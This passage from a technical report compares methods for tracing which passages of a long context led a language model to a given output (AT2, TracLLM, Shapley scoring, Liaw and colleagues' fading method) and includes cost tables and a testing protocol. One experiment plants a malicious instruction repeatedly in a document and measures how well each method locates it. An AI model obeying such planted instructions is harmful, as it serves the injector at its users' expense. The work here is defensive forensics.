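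Weights trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as weights trained on the test task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report no dataset on which the learned weights failed. However, all four tasks use English text of moderate length, and one excludes contexts above 20,000 characters, so the results don't show that the weights would work for much longer contexts. Each new model also needs its own trained weights.

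AT2 also makes errors that more training data would not fix. It adds up attention to separate sources, so it can't represent a case where two passages matter only together. Attention also reflects the other words the model could have written. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when the model wrote "cat". A tester can catch large errors with one ablation that removes the highest-scoring sources.

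### Searching a long context by halves

*TracLLM* searches for a fixed number of passages, usually five. It divides the context into a few large groups, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, discards the rest and splits each remaining group in half. It repeats this until each group contains a single passage. For 200 passages, this takes six rounds with at most ten groups each, and the remaining text gets shorter every round.

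TracLLM can score each group with several methods, including Shapley values. It changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest fifth of a group's effects over the random orders. If two passages support an answer only together, each has no effect when it comes before the other, and a plain average would lower its score. TracLLM gives each passage the highest score from any of its methods.

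The main experiments planted the same malicious instruction five times in a long document and asked each method for five passages. Precision is the share of those passages that contained planted text. The model was Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Time | Precision, NarrativeQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.21 | 464 s |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.78 | 648 s |
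| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.71 | 1,043 s |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 s | 0.93 | 4,280 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.96 | 645 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.95 | 5 s |

Leave-one-out fails because four copies of the instruction remain after each removal. TracLLM matches the longer Shapley calculation in about a fifth of the time or less. The method in the last row gives the model one passage at a time, without the rest of the context, and measures the probability of the response. Together, these runs contain only one context's worth of text, so they take little more compute than a single full run.

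Scoring each passage alone therefore finds duplicates with very little compute, but it misses passages that affect the output only together. In another experiment, two planted texts caused the output only in combination. On GPT-4o-mini, scoring passages alone found 14% of these texts, and TracLLM found 95%. GPT-4o-mini provided no response probabilities for this test, so the researchers measured word overlap between the new and original responses.

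TracLLM's scores are useful for ranking passages, but they do not estimate the effect of any particular removal, because the method selects the largest effects and mixes several kinds of score. The search can also miss evidence spread thinly over many passages, as in a summary. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a later method that uses attention weights. It reports significantly better results than earlier methods, which it describes as slower, less accurate or both.

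### Contexts above 100,000 tokens

No published attribution test appears to use contexts longer than 100,000 tokens. *TracLLM* compares running times on inputs of up to 40,000 words, roughly 53,000 tokens. At that length, the Shapley calculation took 18 times as long as TracLLM, with the time estimated from a single example.

The next table applies the cost formula to a 70-billion-parameter model and 50-token sentences. It leaves out attention, the question and the response.

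| Method | Operations, 5,000 tokens | Operations, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $6.9 \times 10^{16}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| With caching | $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Paragraphs of five sentences first, keeping four | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| An 8-billion-parameter model instead | $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Random ablations, 32 or 69 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
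| Each sentence alone | $7.0 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ |

Random ablations become much more attractive as the context grows. If the number of runs ContextCite needs grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, a test that takes 32 runs for 100 sentences would take about 69 for 20,000. Those 69 runs would use about 19 hours of processor time, including attention. This estimate assumes that the number of relevant sentences stays the same, which is doubtful because a million tokens are likely to contain more copies of a fact.

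Hierarchical removal can also start with larger units. Removing 100 sections of 10,000 tokens each, one at a time, takes 100 runs. That is about four days, including the time for attention, before the tester starts removing individual paragraphs.

Liaw and colleagues propose a method whose number of model evaluations does not depend on the length of the context. They fade tokens out gradually and treat the response log-probability as a smooth function of how far each token has faded. One backward pass gives the slope of this function for every token at once. The slope can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a token completely, because that is a large change. They therefore also measure how the slope changes when many tokens fade by random amounts, and use the result to correct each estimate. For the tokens whose estimates are least certain, they measure the effect of complete removal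 directly.

The number of evaluations needed for an error of at most about $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee applies only if the effects of fading many tokens together stay small enough, a condition they call stability. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 1 billion parameters and a small retrieval task. Each evaluation still must process the whole context. Duplicate passages would also still score near zero, because the method estimates leave-one-out scores.

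A simpler way to save time is to split the text into overlapping windows. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports that at 2,048 tokens, windows cut the time for 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds but lowered the method's faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54. The score could drop more on longer inputs, because each window leaves out how its text interacts with passages outside it.

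### A protocol for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose the context has 5,000 tokens in 20 paragraphs of five sentences, and the tester wants to know which of them led to one claim in the response. The following protocol uses forced scoring throughout:

| Step | Full-length runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the claim with the full context and with no context | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Remove each paragraph in turn | 20 | |
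| 3. Give the model each paragraph alone | | 20 |
| 4. Choose the paragraphs that score highest in step 2 or 3, with any copies; remove them together, then keep only them | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Remove 19 random sets with the same number of paragraphs | 19 | |
| 6. Put everything back and remove each sentence of the best three paragraphs in turn | 15 | |
| Total | 56 | 22 |

If the question and response together have 300 tokens, the 78 runs take about $4.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or just under two minutes of processor time. Testing 100 claims would take about three hours. A paragraph that scores highly alone but near zero when removed probably has a copy elsewhere, unless the model can produce the fact without the context. The run without context helps to distinguish these cases.

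If the tester already has an explanation to check, such as the system's own citations, steps 1, 4 and 5 are enough and take 23 runs. If removing the cited paragraphs has a larger effect than removing any of the 19 random sets, a randomly chosen set would match that result at most one time in 20. When the scores come from step 2, this comparison is weaker evidence because the tester chose the paragraphs for the effect of removing them, but it still shows how much damage any removal of that size does.

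The tester can run steps 2, 3 and 6 on a smaller model of the same family, but should always run steps 1, 4 and 5 on the 70-billion-parameter model. If removing the chosen paragraphs hardly changes the claim's probability under the large model, and the run without context shows that the claim doesn't come from memory, the small model has picked the wrong paragraphs or missed a copy of the information elsewhere in the input. If the claim becomes unlikely when the large model is given only the chosen paragraphs, something important is missing from them. Before relying on the small model regularly, the tester should run step 2 on both models for about 20 responses, which adds 400 runs of the large model.

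For a context of 100,000 tokens, the tester can begin with 20 sections of 5,000 tokens and then remove the paragraphs of the best three sections. This adds 60 full-length runs, for a total of 116. Counting the computation for attention, all 116 runs take a little over two hours of processor time per claim, compared with about 38 hours for removing all 2,000 sentences one at a time.
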